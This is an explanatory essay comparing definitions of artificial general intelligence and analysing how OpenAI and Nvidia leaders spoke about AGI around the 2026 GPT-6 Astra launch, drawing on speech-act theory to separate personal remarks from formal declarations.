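# AI leaders' talk of an "AGI era" and formal declarations that AGI has been achieved

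## What AGI means and why companies disagree about it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Exact definitions differ, sometimes by a lot, and whether AGI already exists depends on which one a speaker uses.

Mark Gubrud first used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on military technology, for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, independently came up with the phrase in 2001, and that it became the title of a book by Ben Goertzel. Goertzel's book emphasized solving many kinds of problems and learning to solve new ones, rather than rivalling the brain.

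AGI plays a different role at each of four companies. It is a founding purpose of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. A nonprofit foundation governs OpenAI's for-profit arm, and *Our vision for the future of AGI* gives the company's mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and became its preferred partner for selling what OpenAI then called its "pre-AGI technologies". For some years, AGI was also a condition in a contract between the two companies. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces this history. At Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, AGI is a research goal, and researchers treat it as a milestone that could speed up science and raise productivity. The mission statement of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refers to "transformative AI" rather than AGI.

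### The main definitions

The best-known definition of AGI is economic. OpenAI's 2018 Charter describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison checked archived copies and found that the wording had not changed since at least March 2019.

OpenAI's Charter definition of AGI is hard to apply because its terms are ambiguous. "Highly autonomous" seems to exclude a tool that needs a person at every step, but OpenAI does not say how long the system must work alone. "Outperform humans" could mean the average worker in a job or the best one. "Most" could be a share of occupations, hours worked or wages paid, and these give different answers because well-paid desk jobs make up a larger share of wages than of workers. It is also unclear whether manual work counts. "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind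 paper, guesses that OpenAI did not mean to include it, since the company had closed its robotics division in 2021. But a staffing decision made three years after the Charter is weak evidence of what its words mean.

Morris and colleagues see one advantage in the economic approach, which is that money offers a possible yardstick. They object that some abilities, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, have no clear price, and that economic value appears only once somebody deploys the system. A machine might be able to do a job well but never get to do it for legal or social reasons, and they would still count the ability. A contract lawyer would worry instead that nobody could say on what date the Charter's condition was met. In 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly settled on a profit figure of about $100 billion in place of that condition.

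OpenAI also has a second, looser definition. Its page on the future of AGI, quoted above, defines the term as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and *Planning for AGI and beyond* uses the same phrase. Unlike the Charter's definition, this one doesn't mention autonomy or work. "Generally" might mean "in every respect" or "on the whole", and a system that is excellent at proofs but very poor at remembering recent events would qualify only under the second reading. *Planning for AGI and beyond* also calls the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence", which makes a sharp threshold seem less important than it does in the Charter.

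OpenAI has not publicly chosen between the two. Altman (2026), its chief executive, restated the mission in *Our principles* in April 2026 without defining AGI. That same month, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was asked at an investor's event whether the company had a formal definition. He said it did, then went straight on to his own view that "we're about 80% of the way there" (transcript, *OpenAI's Greg Brockman*, 2026). He did not say what the 80% was a percentage of.

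Cognitive definitions drop the economy and look at the mind. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". The most worked-out version comes from Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, for whom an AGI can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human cognition that psychologists built from a century of test results. It has ten entries:

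- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- long-term memory storage
- long-term memory retrieval
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each ability is worth 10 points, and only a total of 100 signifies AGI. Because no ability can earn more than 10 points, being far better than people at mathematics cannot make up for a weakness elsewhere, and a zero in any ability caps the total at 90. The scheme deliberately leaves out motor skills and touch, and Hendrycks and colleagues say explicitly that they are defining "human-level AI, not economy-level AI".

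Not everyone accepts human ability as the standard for AGI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both of these definitions as inconsistent, arguing that human cognition is itself not very general. It also objects that "cognitive tasks" in Hassabis's definition seems to exclude physical ones such as walking. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, goes further and rejects performance as a measure of intelligence. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns skills it was not prepared for, so he does not count a high score on familiar material as evidence of it.

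The last main type of definition is graded. Morris and colleagues rate a system on performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (across how many tasks it does that well). A general system reaches a level by meeting that level's performance standard on most cognitive tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. It doesn't need a body. They also sorted other people's definitions into their levels, which may be the most useful part of the paper for a newcomer. The view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued in 2023 that the chatbots of that year already were AGI, is at the bottom. Legg's definition (a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do) is in the middle. So is one from Mustafa Suleyman, who later became head of Microsoft's AI division. His test was whether an AI could turn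 $100,000 into $1,000,000 within several months.

| Level | Standard on most cognitive tasks | Definitions that fit it best |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Legg, Suleyman and probably many others |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | none named |
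| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | OpenAI's Charter |
| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | none named (this level is "superintelligence") |

The term AGI therefore covers everything from a 2023 chatbot to a machine that outperforms 99% of skilled adults. Placing OpenAI's Charter in this range takes judgement because OpenAI gives no percentile, and a reader who took "outperform humans" to mean the average worker would place it lower. Morris and colleagues proposed no test and declined to specify what share of tasks a system must pass.

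Google DeepMind's newer framework, from Burnell and colleagues, is a step towards such a test. It divides cognition into ten faculties and places a system within the range of human scores on each one. Its human comparison group differs from those in other proposals. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult, Morris and colleagues use adults who already have the skill in question, and Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. A system could comfortably beat that sample's median in mathematics and still fall short of the median among people who do mathematics for a living.

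### One system, several verdicts

An imaginary AI system excels at mathematics and coding, uses a computer well and has no body. Nothing else is known about it. The example is realistic. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as a model built to work across browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person does.

The system easily meets Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition if it can also hold a conversation on a wide range of topics. It can also count as "generally smarter than humans" if the speaker takes "smarter" to mean better at hard reasoning. A sceptic could still disagree, whatever else we learned about the system, by interpreting "generally" differently.

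The system certainly fails at least one definition of AGI. The psychologist Gary Marcus has proposed five tasks for judging AGI, and one of them is to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, which the system can't do because it has no body.

The system could meet the Charter's definition, but the description leaves out the details needed to tell whether it does. If manual work counts, then nursing, building and cooking all count against the system, and it could qualify only if computer work makes up more than half of the total. If only computer work counts, the system's lack of a body doesn't matter, but mathematics and code are still a small part of what people do at desks. Someone would have to show that the system also outperforms accountants, lawyers and sales staff with little supervision.

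On the ten-ability list, the system gets its 10 points for mathematics. It gets none directly for coding, which isn't one of the ten abilities. Skill with a computer counts only under "speed", where the speed and accuracy of moving a mouse pointer is one of ten items. The system loses no points for lacking a body. But if it keeps nothing from one session to the next, it scores zero on long-term memory storage, as GPT-5 did in 2025, and cannot be AGI on this definition even with full marks in mathematics.

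Many current systems get round this by writing notes to a file and reading them back later, and anyone defining AGI must also decide whether that counts as memory. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman treats it as an implementation detail. He cares whether the system learns and adapts as a user would expect from "a real AI", by whatever mechanism. His interviewer leaned the other way and wondered whether AGI would need a model that learns continuously.

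The graded scheme rates narrow and general ability separately. The system might rank as an Exceptional narrow AI in mathematics and coding, but its general level depends on how it does on most other cognitive tasks. If it reaches the 60th percentile of skilled adults on those, it is a Competent AGI, and if it reaches only the 40th, it is an Emerging one. Chollet would want to see it learn something unfamiliar before judging whether it is AGI.

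In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) similarly tested the common claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. The cognitive and skill-learning definitions did not, and the economic one gave no answer without evidence about jobs. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, and the evidence came from 2024 and 2025, so the results can't be applied to the models of late 2026. But the definitions disagree because they measure different things, which better models won't change.

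### Why the disagreement lasts

Definitions of AGI differ partly because people have different legitimate uses for them. An economist who wants to forecast unemployment needs a different definition from a psychologist who wants to compare minds.

Companies also disagree because the answer is worth money. Aguilera Briones points out that whoever sets the definition also determines when a company can announce AGI, which affects valuations, regulation and contracts. OpenAI wrote the definition in its Charter, and outsiders can't see who inside the company has the authority to revise it. An economic definition this open lets a firm stress how near AGI is when raising capital and how far off it is when talking to regulators. Aguilera Briones adds that a financial interest in the outcome doesn't make a definition false. That seems right, but such an interest is a reason to want someone else to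 certify that AGI has been achieved.

OpenAI's leaders have moved away from the idea that AGI will arrive at a single moment. Sam Altman said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*. Brockman told Stratechery in September 2026 that the company had once expected a point that everyone would recognise as AGI, and that "it hasn't played out like that at all". They may well be right about how progress feels to people working on it, but a gradual process can still have thresholds, as the graded scheme shows, and somebody has to choose them.

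The sentence "AGI has been achieved" is neither true nor false until the speaker names a definition, just as nobody can check whether water is deep enough without knowing whether the plan is to paddle or to dive. A pocket calculator fails every definition above, and a machine that could do anything any person can do, including cooking, would pass nearly all of them. The systems people argue about lie between these extremes.

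Press coverage of Astra's launch on 3 September 2026 used two different definitions of AGI, both taken from OpenAI's own words. Franzen compared the model with the Charter's standard of "economically valuable work". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, wrote that OpenAI defines AGI as systems generally smarter than humans. Brockman had ended that day's press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". The phrase refers to a period without defining AGI or naming a system, so it differs from a declaration that a particular system is AGI.

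## What OpenAI said, and did not say, when it launched GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra on a Thursday, first to a limited group of business customers and over the following days to paying ChatGPT users. Before the release, Brockman and several colleagues held a closed press briefing. Several outlets published quotations from it, which together give a fairly complete account of what Brockman said about AGI, although the order of some of his remarks is uncertain.

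Much of the briefing was about the product. Aidan Clark, a vice president of research, described the largest training run in the company's history, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips used to train AI models) at a site in Texas. Earlier OpenAI models played a significant part in supervising the run. Brockman singled out "computer use", Astra's ability to operate ordinary software through the screen.

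### What Brockman told reporters

Brockman's case for AGI, as far as he made one, rested on computer use. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that Brockman thought the model could count as the start of the "AGI era". He told reporters that in OpenAI's first days, researchers there discussed training an agent on the pixels, keyboard and mouse that a person at a desk works with. As Franzen explains the argument, companies have until now had to build a separate connector for each program they want an AI to use. An agent that can use the screen could do without many of these connectors, because software already has an interface designed for a very general intelligence, the human user.

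This is a decent argument that Astra is general in one sense, because much office work is done on a computer and the model can at least attempt it. But attempting a job is a long way from doing it better than people do, which is the standard in OpenAI's Charter. Neither Forlini nor Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, quotes Brockman defining AGI.

Brockman acknowledged that the term is vague. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report by Frederic Lardinois of the technology site The New Stack, in which Brockman calls AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Brockman also said that AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in one big moment. "It's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era," he told the reporters. According to Forlini, he also thought it "reasonable" if anyone wanted to call Astra the first AGI model.

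Taken literally, those sentences commit Brockman to very little. He was describing what other people might reasonably feel, and they could still be mistaken.

He then imagined people a couple of years later looking back and asking when AGI really came into being. He thought the answer was "going to be about this time", according to Gizmodo, which was relaying Wired's account. Fried quotes him as adding, "I think it might be about this model". So he was surer of the date than of the model. His forecast is about what people will say later, and they could say it for reasons that have little to do with Astra. People might start using the word "AGI" more loosely over the next few years. Or a much stronger later system might make 2026 look like an obvious turning point, in which case Astra would get credit for what came after it.

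His plainest statement, which Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) quotes from TechCrunch's report, was "For me personally, I do think we're there." He didn't say "might" or appeal to what others may reasonably feel. In April he had put OpenAI at about 80% of the way to AGI, so by his own reckoning, whatever it measured, the company had covered the remaining 20% in five months.

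Reporters also differed over what "we're there" meant. Fried took it to mean that OpenAI had reached AGI, but that users would decide whether Astra in particular qualified. Constantin, relaying the Washington Post, wrote that Brockman had said Astra itself qualifies. The quotation Constantin gives is less definite. Brockman left it "up to the reader to decide for themselves" whether Astra qualified "for them", then added that he thought "we're there". He could have meant that OpenAI's technology as a whole had reached AGI, without singling out Astra. By saying "for them", he also left each reader to choose a definition of AGI.

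According to Lardinois, a reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Android Authority words the question more loosely, as whether Astra represented AGI's arrival. In both accounts, Brockman answered that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger for OpenAI and had become more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

His point seems to have been that a declaration would no longer have a contractual effect, because the old condition in the Microsoft contract was gone. That is a good reason to care less about whether OpenAI makes a declaration, but it leaves open whether OpenAI was making one, which a simple yes or no would have settled if Lardinois has the question right. Android Authority concludes that Brockman stopped short of declaring AGI on the company's behalf. That is the natural reading, although in the published quotations he doesn't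 say that OpenAI was *not* declaring it.

The words "for me personally" made "we're there" a statement of Brockman's own belief. Without them, a listener could have taken it as the company's view, because Brockman is OpenAI's president and co-founder and was speaking on the record at an event OpenAI had arranged to promote a product. He has seen more of the evidence than most people, but he also has more reason than most to interpret it generously.

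Brockman then closed with "Welcome to the AGI era". Siegler predicted that day that every headline would be that line, however carefully Brockman had hedged first. He found the flippancy "a bit disappointing" because he thought OpenAI had done much to make the term so loaded.

### What the company published that day

OpenAI's main launch document, *GPT-6 Astra*, is a long post on its website. The letters "AGI" appear in the post's English text only in the name of Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles. OpenAI does not claim in the post that Astra is AGI, is close to AGI or belongs to an AGI era.

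OpenAI's launch post doesn't call Astra AGI, though it praises the model highly in other ways. It introduces Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" ("aligned" roughly means that it does what people intend) and later calls it the world's best model for computer use. A company has more freedom to praise its product in a launch post than in a technical document, so the omission is better evidence of a deliberate choice here than it would be there. Even so, the post doesn't deny that Astra is AGI.

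In the post, two outsiders come closer to Brockman's language than OpenAI does. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, writes, "The story is: end of one era, start of another." The quote appears under a heading about scientific discovery, next to new results on the gaps between prime numbers, and Burnham doesn't say which era has ended. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, writes that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark", which is a claim about one benchmark. OpenAI chose to print both remarks and presumably liked how they sounded, but quoting outsiders' praise is weaker than making the claim itself.

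The post also lacks the evidence one would want before applying the Charter's definition. Its results tables compare Astra with OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol and several models from Anthropic and Google, but include no results for accountants or engineers doing the same tasks. OpenAI did compare Astra with people on the time some chores take. According to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, the company said the time needed for apartment hunting would fall from six hours to under ten minutes. That saving is useful, but it is little evidence of how Astra compares with people at most economically valuable work.

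OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed" and never mentions AGI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the full report on the model's tests and risks, opens with nearly the same text. In both, OpenAI itself states that Astra has reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability under its internal safety policy. OpenAI could evidently have made an equally specific statement about AGI. NDTV described the official documentation as a whole as dealing with capabilities, safety measures and cybersecurity risks "rather than formally declaring AGI".

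Altman announced the model on X. In the opening of his message, which NDTV reprinted, he speaks for the company, writing "we hope" that Astra will "begin to enable" a new generation of entrepreneurship and scientific discovery, and "we believe" that it is the best model in the world for a list of uses that includes coding and professional work. The opening does not mention AGI.

Only one launch-day text links Astra to AGI, and its origin is uncertain. *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, starts with several short announcements, one of which describes Astra's phased release to everyone as "helping ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity". Two other lines in the thread match posts from OpenAI's X account that NDTV reproduced, so OpenAI may well have written the AGI line too.

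Even if it is, the line can be read in two ways. It could imply that Astra is AGI, since giving Astra to everyone would then be how everyone gets the benefit. Or it could be the company's mission statement, which companies often attach to product announcements. The mission has been about AGI since long before anyone thought a model had achieved it, and OpenAI could have written the same sentence about a much weaker system. The second reading seems likelier, but whoever wrote the line apparently made little effort to rule out the first.

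Some reports nevertheless attributed a claim about AGI to the company. Franzen wrote that OpenAI says the model "likely marks the onset" of AGI, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that the company said Astra "meaningfully approximates" it. Neither claim is in the launch post. Franzen had seen launch materials in advance, so his wording may come from those, but a simpler explanation is that both outlets paraphrased Brockman, OpenAI's president, and attributed his view to the company. He had marked that view as personal, and OpenAI's published documents don't support presenting it as an official position.

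### Altman's "irrelevant marketing term"

A few days before the launch, Altman reportedly called AGI "an irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast and complained that it was very poorly defined (Hermes, 2026, *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era*).

Altman's remark is thinly sourced. Hermes's piece is a post on a personal blog, and its writer refers to itself in passing as a model, so an AI system probably wrote it. The post doesn't name the podcast or give the question Altman was answering. Its headline dates the remark to two days before the launch, and its text to "a few days" before. It lists a launch-day Guardian article among its sources and credits the Guardian's Robert Booth with noticing how much the two executives' remarks clashed, so the quotation most likely comes from that article. It is hard to know how seriously Altman meant the phrase without the question, but he introduced it with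 "going to say it's like", which suggests he was trying it out.

The remark is believable, though, because Altman had been saying similar things for a year. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) recounts that by August he was saying the term wasn't useful. Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI...* (2025) quotes him telling CNBC that it was "not a super useful term". That comment also came around a launch, in reply to a question about GPT-5. Calling AGI irrelevant in September 2026 goes further in the same direction.

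But Altman has also suggested on the Big Technology Podcast that AGI might already have "whooshed by", according to Windows Central. He told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", but took that back a few days later. Techyes' *Sam Altman kinda sorta almost declares AGI* quotes him as saying, "I meant that as a spiritual statement, not a literal one." He conceded that getting to AGI would still need "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs".

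Brockman, at the Astra briefing, and Altman have both used the word "spiritual" about AGI. This may be a coincidence, or it may be how people at OpenAI have come to talk about AGI. Altman used the word to withdraw a claim, whereas Brockman used it to explain what AGI now means to the company and stood by his own belief that it had arrived. But the effect on a listener is much the same, because no test could show a spiritual statement to be false.

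Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's two most prominent leaders, didn't contradict each other on whether AGI has arrived, although their statements, made within a week of each other, may seem to conflict. Altman was talking about the term and Brockman about a moment in history, and a person can find the term vague while believing that AGI has arrived. Brockman expressed both views at the same briefing, where he called AGI fuzzy and also said that "we're there". Altman's comment to Forbes suggests that his view is close to Brockman's, at least when he is speaking loosely. According to Siegler, Altman also joined Brockman on launch day in presenting Astra as something people would look back on as the arrival of AGI, although Siegler doesn't quote Altman's words.

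Brockman and Altman do differ on how much the word matters. Brockman calls AGI a "mission concept". Altman calls the term irrelevant, which is strange because he had restated that mission a few months earlier, in April. Perhaps he meant that the term is useless as a label for particular models, which would be compatible with keeping AGI as a long-term aim, but the quotation is too short to tell.

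Their remarks also weaken each other. If AGI is a marketing term, then "Welcome to the AGI era" is at least partly marketing. Siegler reached this conclusion without mentioning Altman's remark. He thought Brockman was treating AGI as the marketing term it had become, and saw no downside for OpenAI in doing so. The vaguer a term is, the easier it is to say truthfully that "we're there", and the less anyone learns from hearing it. Brockman may still believe what he said and have a good private reason for it, but nobody else can agree or disagree with him until he names a definition.

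### The weeks after the launch

Stratechery published its interview with Brockman on 4 September, but Ben Thompson, who runs the publication, recorded it before the announcement. Brockman had already described AGI's arrival as gradual in that interview, so his similar remarks to reporters at the briefing were probably not improvised. The interview can't count as later confirmation of those remarks.

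OpenAI kept revising the system card through September. The change log records corrected health scores, clearer descriptions of the alignment tests and a new appendix on two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On 29 September the company added an appendix on "dots", which are agents that run on Astra. It described them in the log as "remarkably capable, always-on agents built to handle everything". None of the logged changes concerns AGI, although "built to handle everything" implies very general ability.

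Altman did something similar four days after the launch, when he told Axios that with Astra, anyone who wants a company now has "genius-level employees in every area of expertise". The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of 'sobering' AI* points out how small his examples were. One was a person who had built software with an earlier model and sold it to 50 customers at around $500 a month. Another was a computer game that Altman thought probably only OpenAI's staff would find funny. Neither example comes close to supporting his claim. But genius-level employees in every field would outperform most people at most desk work. So if he meant it literally, and if manual work doesn't count, his claim was nearly as strong as saying that Astra is AGI under the Charter's definition.

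## From a passing remark to a formal declaration: the kinds of statement

Brockman's "we're there" and Altman's "genius-level employees" are hard to compare because they differ in several ways at once. Brockman used the word AGI without defining it, and spoke for himself. Altman left the word out and made a very large claim about a product his company was selling. Ranking such remarks by how confident they sound doesn't help much, because a joke can be more definite than a contract. It works better to ask five questions about each one:

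- For whom does the speaker speak?
- What exactly does the speaker claim?
- Which definition of AGI is in use?
- In what medium does the statement appear?
- What follows from making it?

An executive may be speaking personally or for the company, and a job title doesn't show which. Brockman was OpenAI's president at the time of the Astra briefing, but he still marked his view as personal. The word "we" is also ambiguous, since it can mean a company, an industry or humanity. Even when executives speak officially, they have authority only over their own company's position, so the head of a chipmaker can't declare anything on behalf of the AI developer that buys its chips.

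Claims about AGI also vary in strength. "We know how to build AGI" is about a plan, "AGI is close" is a forecast, and "we are in the AGI era" is about a period of history. All three could be true of a company that has no AGI. A formal declaration must state that the company has achieved AGI.

The day after Astra's launch, Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, distinguished the start of an AGI era from the arrival of an AGI system. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) treats Brockman's remark as a historical claim, quite different from "We have measured AGI and Astra passed." It compares the AGI era to the smartphone era, which began with phones that lacked many of today's features. In one respect the comparison works against Brockman, because the first smartphone, though crude, was a smartphone, while Astra may not be AGI. Bauschard settled on "proto-AGI".

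As for definitions, a speaker can name one, accept somebody else's or leave the matter open. Most leave it open.

The medium matters mainly as evidence of how carefully a statement was worded. A company can check a system card or a regulatory filing line by line before releasing it, which it can't do with an answer on a podcast. But a podcast answer could still be a formal declaration, for example if Altman said he was announcing, on behalf of OpenAI, that the company had achieved AGI.

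A personal view becomes an official company position when the company adopts it in its own name. An official position is a formal declaration if the company states explicitly that it has achieved AGI, and a formal declaration is binding if it changes someone's rights or duties. A bolder statement isn't necessarily a more formal one. Brockman's "we're there" is a stronger claim about AGI than anything in OpenAI's launch post, but it commits OpenAI to less. A company could even make a formal declaration that nobody could check, because it didn't say which definition of AGI it was using.

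### Assertions and declarations

What follows from a statement depends on whether it describes something or does something, a distinction the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin drew in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). Someone who says "I name this ship" at a launching gives the ship its name rather than reporting it, provided they have the authority and the setting is right. Austin called such utterances performatives. They misfire if the speaker lacks authority, so a passer-by who grabs the bottle and shouts a name hasn't named the ship. They often work even if the speaker is insincere, as when someone makes a promise without intending to keep it.

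The American philosopher John Searle sorted speech acts into classes in the 1970s. In his scheme, an assertion commits the speaker to something being true, and the speaker is wrong if it isn't. A declaration makes something true by saying it, as when a manager with the power to dismiss people says "You're fired" and the employee loses the job. Searle stressed that nearly all declarations require an institution, such as a court or a company, and a speaker who holds the right position in it.

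A court's verdict has features of both an assertion and a declaration, which makes it the best model for a formal declaration that AGI has been achieved. A neighbour who says "he did it" makes an assertion, which is right or wrong. A court that finds the same man guilty also makes a claim about what he did, but its verdict gives him a conviction without changing what happened. Even if the claim is false, he remains convicted until another court overturns the verdict.

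If OpenAI published a post tomorrow saying "We have achieved AGI", the post would be an assertion. OpenAI has the authority to name its models, so it could call one "AGI-1", but it can't make a model outperform humans at most economically valuable work by declaring that it does. If the whole board signed the statement, it would be more official and more embarrassing to retract, but it would still be an assertion, true or false for reasons outside the company's control.

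A contract or rule can give a declaration of AGI formal consequences. If two companies agree that certain rights end once a board determines that AGI exists, the board's determination ends those rights even if the board has misjudged the technology. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, recounts reports that OpenAI's nonprofit board had this kind of discretion under the company's 2019 agreement with Microsoft. The board could only have decided whether AGI had arrived for the purposes of the agreement, so its decision would have given a psychologist with a different definition no reason to change her mind.

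Ordinary assertions about AGI can still have consequences, since investors, rivals and governments may all act on what a large AI company says, even when no contract is involved. Austin distinguished what a speaker does *in* saying something, such as warning someone, from what the speaker brings about *by* saying it, such as frightening them. An investor who buys shares after hearing that AGI has arrived does so because she believes it or expects others to, whereas a partner who loses rights under a contract loses them whatever he believes.

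Effects on investors are also hard to trace. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, announced on a Sunday in September 2026 that AGI had arrived with Astra. On the next trading day, Nvidia's shares fell 2%, while those of CoreWeave, a data-centre company that depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes the analyst Gil Luria, who thought the market was responding to Astra having made OpenAI's technology the best available. If he is right, Huang's use of the term "AGI" made little difference to investors.

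### The hard cases

Altman's most explicit statement about AGI was a joke. In September 2023 he commented "AGI has been achieved internally" on the Reddit forum r/singularity, as Cuthbertson reported in *ChatGPT boss says he's created human-level AI, then says he's 'just memeing'* (2023). The Algorithmic Bridge's *AGI Has Been Achieved Internally* traces the sentence to an account called "Jimmy Apples", which had posted it on Twitter about a week before. Altman soon edited his comment to say that he was "just memeing" and, according to DailyAI, added that "when AGI is achieved it will not be announced with a Reddit comment".

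On wording alone, Altman's Reddit comment comes closer to a formal declaration than anything else he has said. As chief executive, he stated without a hedge that AGI existed inside the company. It doesn't count as a declaration because he was joking, and, as Austin noted, words spoken in jest don't perform the act they otherwise would. In his edit to the comment, Altman assumed that AGI would be announced some day in a more suitable form. Brockman's answer in 2026, that AGI had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept", makes such an announcement seem less likely.

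Altman's January 2025 essay "Reflections" made a serious statement that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". It did not claim that OpenAI had already built AGI. Altman was OpenAI's chief executive and wrote "we", so he was speaking for the company, but he did so on his personal blog, as TIME noted. That makes the essay very close to an official position. The essay alludes to a definition of AGI without stating it. TIME took Altman to mean the one in OpenAI's Charter, which is reasonable, although OpenAI also has a looser definition, "generally smarter than humans".

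Two weeks later, after rumours that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI spread widely on X, Altman tried to calm people down. *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* (Nolan, 2025) describes him as shutting down the "hype". Whether or not his essay had fed the rumours, he evidently saw a difference between knowing how to build AGI and having it. Kahn recalls that around the same time Altman told Bloomberg that AGI had become "a very sloppy term". That view would give him good reason to add "as we have traditionally understood it" to his claim about knowing how to build AGI.

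Forbes' *The Alchemist of AI* (2026), a long profile of Altman, quotes him as saying that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". Because of the "or", the remark is literally true even if OpenAI was only very close, so Altman hardly needed to retract it a few days later by calling it spiritual. Of the breakthroughs he thought AGI still needed, he added, in the passage that Techyes reproduces, "I don't think we need a big one", which fits the weaker claim, that AGI was close. He kept to that claim later in February in New Delhi, where he said that AGI felt "pretty close at this point", according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close* (2026).

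By July Altman was more specific. On the podcast *Invest Like the Best*, he said that AGI was very close and that he found it hard to name things OpenAI's GPT-5.6 couldn't do, according to *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, 龙's Chinese account of the conversation. He said the model still couldn't keep learning in real time or carry out complex physical tasks on its own. He also conceded that people shift the criteria for AGI, and that OpenAI's staff in 2019 would have called the current models AGI.

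Those two gaps partly define AGI, which makes the July interview more useful than Altman's vaguer remarks. If AGI has to handle complex physical tasks, being very good at operating a computer isn't enough, but computer use was Brockman's main argument for Astra five weeks later. Altman may have been listing differences from people rather than strict requirements. Still, the interview is probably the place to start in checking whether OpenAI's two leaders mean the same thing by AGI.

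In another interview published the same week, Altman said humanity was already in the singularity, a term that usually means a period of runaway technological change. *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary, reports him adding that the change follows an exponential curve with no single moment of ignition. People usually expect the singularity to come with or after AGI, but Altman said we were already in it while he was still waiting for AGI. He can say this because there are no agreed criteria for when an era begins, which is also true of "Welcome to the AGI era".

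Huang's statement of March 2026 is unusual because it came with a definition. The podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether, within five to twenty years, an AI could start a technology company and grow it until it was worth $1 billion. "I think it's now," Huang replied. "I think we've achieved AGI." Roytburg credits Huang with this definition, but Kahn's account of the exchange shows that Fridman supplied it. Huang then made the definition easier to meet by noting that Fridman hadn't required the company to stay that valuable: "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever."

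Later in the podcast Huang put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at "zero percent". Field, in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Been Achieved*, read this as an apparent retreat, but it need not be one. An AI could build a company that is briefly worth $1 billion and still have no chance of building one worth more than $4 trillion after 33 years under the same chief executive. Huang's caveat does show how little he had claimed. Most people who saw the words "we've achieved AGI" would have taken them to mean more than a lucky start-up. Even on Fridman's definition nobody had produced an example, and six months later Luria was still calling an AI-built billion-dollar business "a hypothetical".

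In September Huang announced that AGI had arrived, this time without defining it. He did so in a post on X congratulating OpenAI on going from ChatGPT to Astra in four years, according to 凤凰网科技's *黄仁勋回应OpenAI发布Astra* (2026), a Chinese report. He also said that another 400,000 GPUs were on their way. His claim is blunter than Brockman's and is about a particular model. But Huang can't speak for OpenAI. He was giving the opinion of a well-informed supplier while advertising his chips.

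The table sets these cases beside two imaginary ones, which show what the higher steps would look like.

| Statement | Speaks for | Claim | Definition | Medium | Effect under a contract or rule | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
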